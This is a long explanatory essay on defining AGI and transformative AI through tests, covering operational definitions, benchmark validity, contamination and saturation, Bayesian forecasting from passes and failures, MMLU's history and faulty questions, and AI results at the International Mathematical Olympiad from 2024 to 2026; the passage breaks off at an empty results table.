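# Defining AGI and transformative AI by tests: what exams, Turing tests, olympiad medals and demonstrated work can establish

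## What it means to define AGI or transformative AI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide that range is and which people the system has to match. The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's paper about future wars, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Under this definition, a system counted if it could replace human brains in jobs like running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious or resembled the brain.

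Around 2002 the researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel admits that he didn't love the term and that each of its three words has problems. He says, for instance, that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means. The name stuck anyway. In its 2018 charter OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

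People instead define transformative AI by its effect on the world, usually a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some definitions of AGI have also shifted towards effects. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

Definitions like these are good enough for conversation but not much use to anyone who has to decide whether AGI or transformative AI has arrived. A forecasting site that asks when AGI will arrive must eventually close the question, so it writes resolution criteria, the conditions for answering yes or no. Two people betting on the outcome need such criteria too, before they start to disagree. Companies also make promises that depend on the definition. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping,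 a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". What counts as success depends on how AGI is defined. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI again.

Governments have a similar difficulty, since a rule about AGI needs some way to tell which systems it covers. Google DeepMind's proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) says that the lack of a measure makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern it. By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived or was about to. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others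 AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

### What an operational definition has to fix

An operational definition names a procedure whose outcome decides whether the term applies. For example, we could say that AGI exists if, by 31 December 2030, a single AI system does at least as well as the median of 1,000 randomly chosen adults on each of 40 unpublished tasks, in a test run by an independent laboratory. This may be a poor account of intelligence, but it is specific enough to settle a bet, unlike "most economically valuable work".

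The example has five parts, and changing any of them can change the answer from yes to no. The first is the set of tasks. OpenAI's phrase leaves open whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

Another element is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the machine. A sample of professors would give a different baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

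The pass mark determines how much of that human range the system must cover. People use "human-level" both for beating the median person on every task and for reaching the 99th percentile on every task, which is much harder. Testers must also set the pass mark before the results come in, because anyone who looks through enough finished tests will find some that a favoured system passed.

A test also needs a way to judge the answers. Often a program does this, and it can judge them wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and automated tests decide whether a proposed fix works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, which built the set, reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. They found material flaws in the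 tests or the problem descriptions in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned, so good solutions failed.

The date is the simplest part, and it matters most to bettors. Without one, nobody who bets against AGI can ever collect.

Even with conditions this precise, two people can agree that a system has met all of them and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the conditions are only a proxy for AGI.

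### From a score to a claim

When an AI system passes a test, people tend to conclude that it can do the tasks in the test, that it has the general ability the tasks were chosen to indicate, or that it will change the world. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before and needs its own evidence.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain that runs from a phenomenon through a task and a metric to a claim. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school maths questions. They are more wary of interpreting its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

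Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. One way to check it is to see whether tests of the same ability agree. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), if MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. If it doesn't, at least one of the two measures something else. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

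A more basic problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet from one SWE-bench Verified problem, the model produced the exact change that a human programmer had made to fix it. Every leading model OpenAI tested, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce either the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for at least some tasks. Passing a test this way shows only that a system can do the tasks it has already seen.

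A test score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that supplies its inputs, tools and memory. If a test is meant to probe memory for historical events but the harness includes a search tool, the result measures the ability to search the internet. Burnell and colleagues liken attributing such a score to the model alone to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because people will use it that way, but they want the human participants to have the same tools.

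A single overall score can also hide a jagged profile, in which abilities are far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. A less extreme system could score at the 99th percentile of people in nine mental faculties and at the 5th in a tenth, such as learning. Its average would be about the 90th percentile, like that of a very able person, but Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would fail at some real-world tasks that most humans can manage.

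Finally, tests saturate, meaning that the leading systems come to score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, saturated quickly, with the top systems on near-identical scores. Saturation is different from reaching human level, since two systems can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each of 60 benchmarks with the noise expected in the scores, and rated 29 of the benchmarks highly or very highly saturated. The paper's index measures how close the leading scores are to each other, and they can be close but low, so the result doesn't show that AI has mastered 29 kinds of task. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks,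 so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Where a test is valid and the top scores are near its ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues interpret saturation as real mastery of the task.

None of this shows that a system would change the world. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A system's practical value also depends on its speed, price and reliability, and on whether anyone is willing to hand over the work. For example, a system that books a flight in one minute is worth more than one that needs six hours. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to show how scores on their proposed faculties relate to practical performance. Conversely, a system with very uneven abilities could transform an industry while failing any reasonable test of generality.

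### How far a pass or a failure should move a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. The probability that some system will pass a particular test is 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is not, so the test is easy in the sense that a pass is likely either way.

Out of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that look alike to this forecaster, AGI is near in 200. An AI passes the test in 190 of those 200 and in 480 of the other 800. AGI is therefore near in 190 of the 670 worlds with a pass, so a pass raises the forecast from 20% to about 28%. AGI is near in only 10 of the 330 worlds with a failure, so a failure cuts the forecast to about 3%.

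Failing an easy test should change a forecast of AGI far more than passing it, because systems on the verge of AGI almost never fail such a test, while many lesser systems pass it. The forecaster also half expected the pass, so the forecast already mostly reflected it.

With a hard test, by contrast, a pass changes the forecast more than a failure does. Suppose the chance of a pass is only 0.4 if AGI is near, and 0.02 if it is not. A pass then raises the forecast to 83%, while a failure lowers it only to 13%, because failure was likely in both cases.

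The table adds two of the defects described above. In the third row, leaked questions turn three in ten failures on the hard test into passes. In the fourth, a faulty marking program fails a quarter of the attempts that deserved to pass the easy test.

| Test (all numbers invented) | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if it is not | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure |
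|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% | 3% |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.02 | 83% | 13% |
| Hard, with leaked questions | 0.58 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |
| Easy, with faulty marking | 0.71 | 0.45 | 28% | 12% |

Contamination, where a test's answers are in the system's training data, makes a pass poor evidence of ability. A failure is still as informative as before, because the system failed despite having seen the answers. Marking that rejects correct answers has the opposite effect, weakening the evidence from a failure but not from a pass. So the first thing to check after a surprising pass is whether the questions leaked, and after a surprising failure, whether the marking was sound.

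I think most disputes about what a pass means are about the second column of numbers, the chance of a pass when AGI is not near. On the easy test, someone who suspects that a narrow trick would be enough might put that chance at 0.9 instead of 0.6, and a pass then moves their forecast from 20% to 21%. Someone who thinks only general intelligence could pass might put it at 0.1, and the same result moves their forecast to 70%. Musser recalls that the field used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, such as the programs that beat people at chess and Go. This is sometimes moving the goalposts, but a person who learns that a program can win at chess and do nothing else has reason to think chess is a weaker test of AGI, and should raise that number.

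Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but usually not by as much as people think. If two easy tests were independent, apart from both depending on whether AGI is near, passing both would raise the forecast from 20% to about 39%. Tests that share a format and take their questions from the same public websites are not independent in that way, because whatever got the system through one may well have got it through the other.

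## MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam for language models. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), it was the dominant general benchmark through 2023. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models kept reaching human level on older language tests within about a year of the tests' release, yet remained far worse than people at understanding language as a whole. MMLU covers subjects that people have to study, whereas many of the older tests covered abilities that almost every child has.

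Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources. Some came from practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and others from undergraduate courses. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law and include marketing and nutrition. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, and each question has four options, one of which the answer key marks as correct.

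One medical question describes a man whose surgeons removed his thyroid because of cancer. They tied off several blood vessels on the left side of his neck, and his blood calcium is now low. The candidate must choose which of four vessels was damaged. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which supplies the glands that regulate calcium. A high-school maths question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but a candidate who only subtracts 25 from 100 will choose 75.

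In the original procedure, the tester shows the model up to five solved questions from the same subject and then a new one. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to explain its answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets full credit.

Random guessing scores 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues report that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. They estimate expert performance at 89.8%, but no group of experts sat the whole exam. Where possible, they used the 95th-percentile score from the real exam that a subject's questions came from, such as about 87% for medical licensing. They made an educated guess for the other subjects. The 89.8% is therefore an estimate of how a panel with a strong candidate in every subject would score. A single doctor or lawyer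 would do much worse, so a system that scores 90% has more breadth than any individual expert.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the strongest model of its kind in 2020, scored 43.9%. Its scores already varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. It did better at college mathematics (35.0%) than at elementary mathematics (29.9%), although students learn elementary mathematics first. It could list the rules for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3 instead of 4.

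### From 44% to more than 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues thought their exam was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and were unsure whether larger versions of existing models would be enough to solve it. Scores on their leaderboard rose quickly. A version of GPT-3 with extra training reached 53.9%, Gopher reached 60.0% in 2021, and Chinchilla reached 67.5% in 2022.

This was faster than forecasters expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to forecast the best MMLU score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The central forecast for 2022 was 57.1%, ten points below Chinchilla's score. *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes the result as well outside the forecasters' intervals. Under the resolution criteria reproduced there, a system counted only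 if its developers had not specifically trained it on MMLU data and its score appeared in a published paper or an official announcement.

The forecasters then made new predictions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, reasoned that a model combining Chinchilla's general knowledge with the scientific skill of Minerva, a Google model, would already score 74.2%. Adding progress slightly slower than the past trend gave him 85%, and he settled on a median of 83%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, less than he thought existing methods could achieve. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, above both medians.

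Steinhardt's review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), placed that result at the 66th percentile of his own forecast and far outside Hypermind's. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. He attributes most of the gain to larger models, which settles the doubt Hendrycks and colleagues had expressed. One Hypermind participant said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of the surprise therefore came from models that laboratories had already built but not yet announced.

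In 2022 Metaculus forecasters expected MMLU scores of 88% by 2024 and 93% by 2025. Steinhardt took the second figure to mean that one model would match experts on a wide variety of written subject exams. The score would support that claim, but not the much larger claim that a model matches experts at their jobs. The question closed in June 2025, and Metaculus still listed it as unresolved in November. Resolving it requires a published score and someone to look it up.

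Developers no longer always publish MMLU scores. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU, but the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score. A score is often missing because the developer prefers harder tests, but a developer can also drop a test to save money or to look better.

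### How much knowledge a score implies

A multiple-choice score overstates what a system knows, because some guesses are right. Suppose a system knows a share *k* of the answers and picks blindly among the four options for the rest. Its expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. A system that scores 80% would therefore know about 73% of the answers.

| Who or what | MMLU score | Share of answers known, if the rest are blind guesses |
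|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 25% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 67.5% | 57% |
| An invented system | 80.0% | 73% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 82% |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 86% |

The correction matters most at the bottom of the range. GPT-3's 43.9% is almost half the expert level, but the formula implies that it could identify only a quarter of the answers without guessing. The formula also assumes that a system either can identify the right answer or guesses at random among all four options. A system that could always rule out two wrong options, but had to guess between the other two, would score 50%. The formula would credit it with a third of the answers, although it could not identify any of them outright.

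Faulty questions, by contrast, make a system look more ignorant than it is. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) report that 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. From these 5,700 questions, known as MMLU-Redux, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, while others have two correct options, no correct option or an unclear meaning. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without supplying the equation. In a logic question, the answer key marks a formula as correct but marks the same formula without a redundant pair of brackets as wrong. The law questions assume American law without specifying it.

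A system that knew every true answer would lose the point wherever the answer key was wrong. If the key were wrong for all of the 6.49% of questions that are flawed, the system could score at most 93.5% through knowledge alone. The real maximum is probably a little higher, because some flawed questions are merely unclear and have a usable key. If a perfect system got a quarter of the flawed questions right by luck, it would score 95.1%.

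On the same assumption, a system that scores 90% can answer about 93% of the sound questions without guessing. Correcting only for guessing would give 87%. Flawed questions account for roughly half of the points such a system loses. At this level, one system may lead another by a point only because its answers match more of the mistakes in the answer key.

The errors are also unevenly spread. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had some flaw and about a third had the wrong answer in the key, so a perfect virologist would score only about 67%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the sound ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first once Gema and colleagues removed the flawed questions. At least one bet on AI progress, made in 2022, has an MMLU condition. If such a bet required 80% in every subject, a system could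 fail on virology alone, however much it knew.

The checkers did not always agree on whether a question was flawed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 1.0 for formal logic but 0.67 for virology. The 6.49% figure is therefore an estimate that depends partly on their judgement.

Programming tests have the same problem. OpenAI's engineers found flaws in about 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the full set. If none of these can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and it is lower still if any of the 362 problems that the engineers did not review are also flawed.

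The ceiling also matters for forecasts. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reviews a survey in which participants expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The actual top score was 81%. Honest problem-solving probably could not have earned 88% because some of the problems are faulty, so the miss may reflect those faults as much as any slowness in AI progress.

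As systems improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of the ones they still get wrong. The last few points on an old test therefore provide little information about a system's ability.

### Memorised answers and changes of wording

A high MMLU score could also come from memorising the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-3. If the model had memorised the questions, their wording should have been unusually predictable to it in the subjects where it scored best. Instead, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.43 when the prompt included no solved examples and −0.56 when it included some. The researchers also note that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages.

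This is decent evidence about GPT-3 and almost none about later systems. The check compared whole subjects, so it could have missed scattered memorised questions. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues then put the exam online, so any model later trained on internet text may have been trained on it. The rule in the forecasting questions against training on MMLU data covers deliberate training, but a developer can follow it and still have the exam questions somewhere in trillions of words of training text.

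Gema and colleagues found a hint of memorisation in models' results on the flawed questions. Where the answer key is wrong, a system that works out the true answer should score badly, while one that has memorised the key should still score well. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. This is suggestive at most, because some of the flawed questions are unclear but have a correct key, so a system can get them right without having seen them before.

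Small changes in presentation can also affect a score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy was often similar under different formats, but UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions, lost several percentage points when they left out a marker at the end of the input. The order of the options may also matter, because the program compares only four letters and a model may choose one of them too often. Testers can easily check for this by shuffling the options and repeating the test, since a system that can identify the right answer should choose it wherever it appears.

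Gema and colleagues list GPT-4 at 91% on all the human sexuality questions, but at 43% on the sound ones alone. Removing bad questions can't explain the fall. GPT-4 got only 9 in every 100 questions wrong, so they would have had to remove at least 84 in every 100 to bring its score down to 43%, and even in virology only 57 in 100 were flawed. The 91% came from a public leaderboard, so the two runs probably differed in some way, perhaps in the format of the answers or in how often GPT-4 declined to answer questions about sex. The fall therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 knew less about the subject than its original score suggested.

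### Harder exams and the broken trend line

Researchers responded to the high scores by writing harder exams. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has more questions that require reasoning and up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to about 10%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% means it knows about 67% of the answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 60% on MMLU.

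Paid experts wrote GPQA's graduate-level science questions and tried each other's, to check whether the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research institute Epoch AI, argued on its podcast that this effort kept the test useful for about two years. It came out at the end of 2023, before today's reasoning models, and in his view was only really saturated in the winter of 2025. Some maths tests that were supposed to be hard stopped being so as soon as OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model.

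Humanity's Last Exam goes further and includes only questions that every model tested on them had failed. This guarantees low scores at the start, whatever the questions measure. Unless human reviewers catch them, questions with wrong answer keys also tend to get in, since every model fails those too. In late 2025, 60 forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score by the end of that year to be about 50%, which would still leave plenty of room for improvement.

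New exams do not necessarily last longer than old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, draws on Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Each change of exam also interrupts the record of scores. Plotting MMLU scores up to 2023, continuing with MMLU-Pro, and extending the line to a date for AGI assumes that the two sets of scores can be joined. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested this assumption by fitting a straight line, on several scales, to the scores of six systems with scores on both exams. A slope of 1 would mean that the new exam is just harder by a constant amount, so a forecaster could convert scores by adding or subtracting that amount.

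On a linear scale, which uses the raw percentages, the slope was 1.312, so a gain of 10 points on MMLU went with a gain of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which replaces a score *p* with the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the slope was 0.976, close to 1. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so a gain near the ceiling counts for more than the same gain in the middle. On a plain logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.984.

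A system might rise from 70% to 75% on MMLU in one year and from 85% to 90% in another. Its progress would be the same in both years on a linear scale, but 1.8 times as large in the second case on a logit scale. Forecasters who extend the trend on different scales will get different dates from the same exam results, and they can't determine from the results alone which scale is right.

Part of Costa's linear slope comes from guessing. The range between blind guessing and a perfect score is 75 points on MMLU and about 90 on MMLU-Pro, so equal gains in knowledge add more points on MMLU-Pro. Correcting both scores for guessing lowers the slope to roughly 1.1.

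The logit result also doesn't prove that the exams are interchangeable. With six systems, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 systems, which become harder to find when developers stop reporting scores on the old exam. He also calls the comparison a stress test, because MMLU-Pro changes the selection of questions and the amount of reasoning required, and nobody has shown that the two exams measure the same ability.

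Revising a test can make new scores hard to compare with old ones, even when the test's aim stays the same. Costa compared two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Across seven systems, the slope of new horizons against old ones, both on logarithmic scales, was 1.206, with an interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Costa proposes running the same systems, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, on both versions before combining the results into one trend.

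### What is left when the exam is exhausted

A near-perfect score on a sound exam is still informative. Burnham points out that models that do well on GPQA can answer other questions of the same kind, and that even a test that systems saturate on its first day replaces a vague impression with a number. High MMLU scores similarly support the claim that the leading systems can recall facts and answer short questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects, with more breadth than any person. Memorisation may have added some points, but only a great deal of it could explain the whole rise from GPT-3.

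MMLU is now an easy test, so another pass hardly changes a forecast of AGI. Answering exam questions like an expert doesn't show that a model can do an expert's work. Each MMLU question includes the information needed to answer it, and the right answer is usually among the four options. The exam doesn't require a model to decide what to ask a patient, notice which fact is missing, or change a treatment that isn't working, all of which a doctor has to do.

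Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) traces the problem to a combination of features that MMLU's successors share with many maths and programming tests. The tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can complete the tasks within several hours and do better than AI. By May 2026 Epoch AI considered this combination obsolete, with GPQA as the emblematic case. Any test that keeps all of these features is now likely to be too easy. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of them and expects the resulting tests to take more time and money.

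Adding pictures is the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked AI systems to find the step in the instruction manual where each part first appears. The top models got about 40% right. The staff had no proper human baseline, but their informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Testers can also make the tasks longer. One suggestion is to have a system play a series of games of *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game, to see whether it improves with practice as people do. Another is to set problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, as Epoch AI does with a collection of open maths problems. Such problems can test for abilities beyond those of humans, although a system could do very well on them and still be unable to do a practical task such as assembling a wardrobe.

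The last option is to accept answers that are hard to grade, which brings a test closer to real work but requires human judges. Epoch AI recommends using judges who already evaluate people's work, such as the reviewers of a law journal or the jury of a short-story contest. Its model is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants.

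## The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959. According to HSBC (2026), the main sponsor of that year's contest, each country or territory sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20. They attempt three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

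Every problem requires a proof, an argument that covers every possible case. A contestant who guesses the right answer but can't prove it earns few points or none. Markers called coordinators decide the scores. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, they follow confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders, and consult each other to keep their marks consistent.

The organisers set the medal cut-offs after the marking, so they change with the difficulty of the paper. Gold required 35 points in 2025. In 2026 it required 29, silver 23 and bronze 16, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British student won gold that year with 29 points, from full marks on four problems, one point on another and zero on the last. A gold medallist may therefore have made no progress on the hardest problems.

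### Bets on a gold medal

Olympiad problems are new each year, and a student who has only memorised methods usually gets stuck on them. Many people therefore thought a machine would need something close to general reasoning to solve them. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin argued that once AI could beat humans at maths, "there won't be anything else fundamental where we're still better". He also said in advance that if he lost, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that researchers still lacked good enough methods for searching through possible arguments.

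Several commenters expected him to win but disagreed about what a win would mean. One pointed out that software can check proofs, so an AI can learn maths by practising against the checker, much as programs learned Go by playing against themselves. Success at maths would then be little evidence of ability at tasks that have no such checker. Another observed that skills that seem to need general intelligence in people have often turned out not to need it in machines.

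The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of computer scientists proposed in 2019, turned a gold medal into an operational definition. An AI system would receive the problems and answer them in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It would have the same time as the students and unlimited computing power, but would receive no partial credit. Its developers would have to release the code before the contest, so that they couldn't train it on the problems and others could repeat the run.

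Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the contest to compare their views of AI progress. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt progress than Christiano did. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on an exam paper at less than 4%.

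Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky's probability of a gold was twice Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold. Without one, the observer should give Christiano only about 52%, because both men had expected that outcome. One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change the weights very much.

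Christiano thought it fairly likely that one of the four years' papers would happen to be easy for machines, and this possibility accounted for most of his 8%. AI reached gold in the last of the four years, and Christiano confirmed that it counted. No AI solved the hardest problem on that year's paper.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2025) says that experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translate the proofs back. The computation took two to three days, while the students had nine hours in total. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules, but the systems were not official entrants.

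A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini model solved five problems and scored 35 points, the cut-off for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Google DeepMind quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming the score and saying that graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. About 10% of the students won gold and five got full marks, according to Dawn (2025).

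OpenAI announced the same score, also from a language model working in ordinary language. The Sizzle, a technology newsletter, reports that OpenAI did not take part in the official process for AI companies and used its own panel of three former medallists to mark the answers.

Google's result had a better claim to official status, but people involved in the contest disputed how official it was. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the result. The coordinator's account describes company representatives at the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the contest, calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators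 is very different from having the IMO's officials endorse the whole process.

The dispute is more about the conditions of the test than about the proofs. Marking schemes and consultation matter most for partial solutions, where one marker might give two points and another four. Google and OpenAI each claimed five complete solutions and nothing for the sixth problem. A complete proof should get seven points from any competent marker. Outsiders had no comparable way to check how the systems produced the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power.

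### Full marks in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 contest in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers graded its solutions.

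*Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that both results went through the IMO's official process. The public evidence for this is mostly the companies' own statements, whereas in 2025 Google could quote the IMO's president. The companies probably took part as they say, since the organisers could easily contradict them, but a published statement from the IMO would settle the matter.

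Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three, according to the journalist Richard Chen in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains how the system worked. It first wrote several candidate proofs. It then checked them for missing conditions and gaps in the logic, and used its criticisms to rewrite and combine them. It could repeat these last two steps many times before submitting anything. It used Python to help with the analysis, but it didn't use Lean.

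In Problem 3, contestants must find how much one player can be sure of keeping in a game about cutting pieces of wood. Students commonly convert the game into a question about which points in a network are connected. The model instead chose pieces whose lengths shrink by a constant factor. It then proved by induction (proving one case and showing that each case implies the next) that the player's losses could never exceed a fixed limit.

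The score belongs to the whole system, not just to the model Xiaohongshu released. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that the developers used an internal branch of the model inside a harness they had built for the contest. Anyone who downloads the released model should not expect it to score 42 points without that harness.

Others soon ran the problems through models that had not entered the contest. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported full marks for four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked these solutions. Such agents can miss a gap in a fluent proof, and nobody outside the test appears to have checked their marks.

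A second unofficial test suggests that these details matter. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding software company Cline, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points at a cost of $3.23. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35, seven fewer than Das gave the same model on the same exam. The two tests may have differed in harness, number of attempts or strictness of marking.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Cline's title, scored 30 points for about 12 cents, one point above the cut-off for gold. It solved three problems completely and earned nine points of partial credit on the others. If a marker had taken away two of those nine points, it would have received silver. The IMO's marking schemes and consultation are most useful for close results like this one.

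| System | Score | Time or cost | Who marked it | Did the organisers confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
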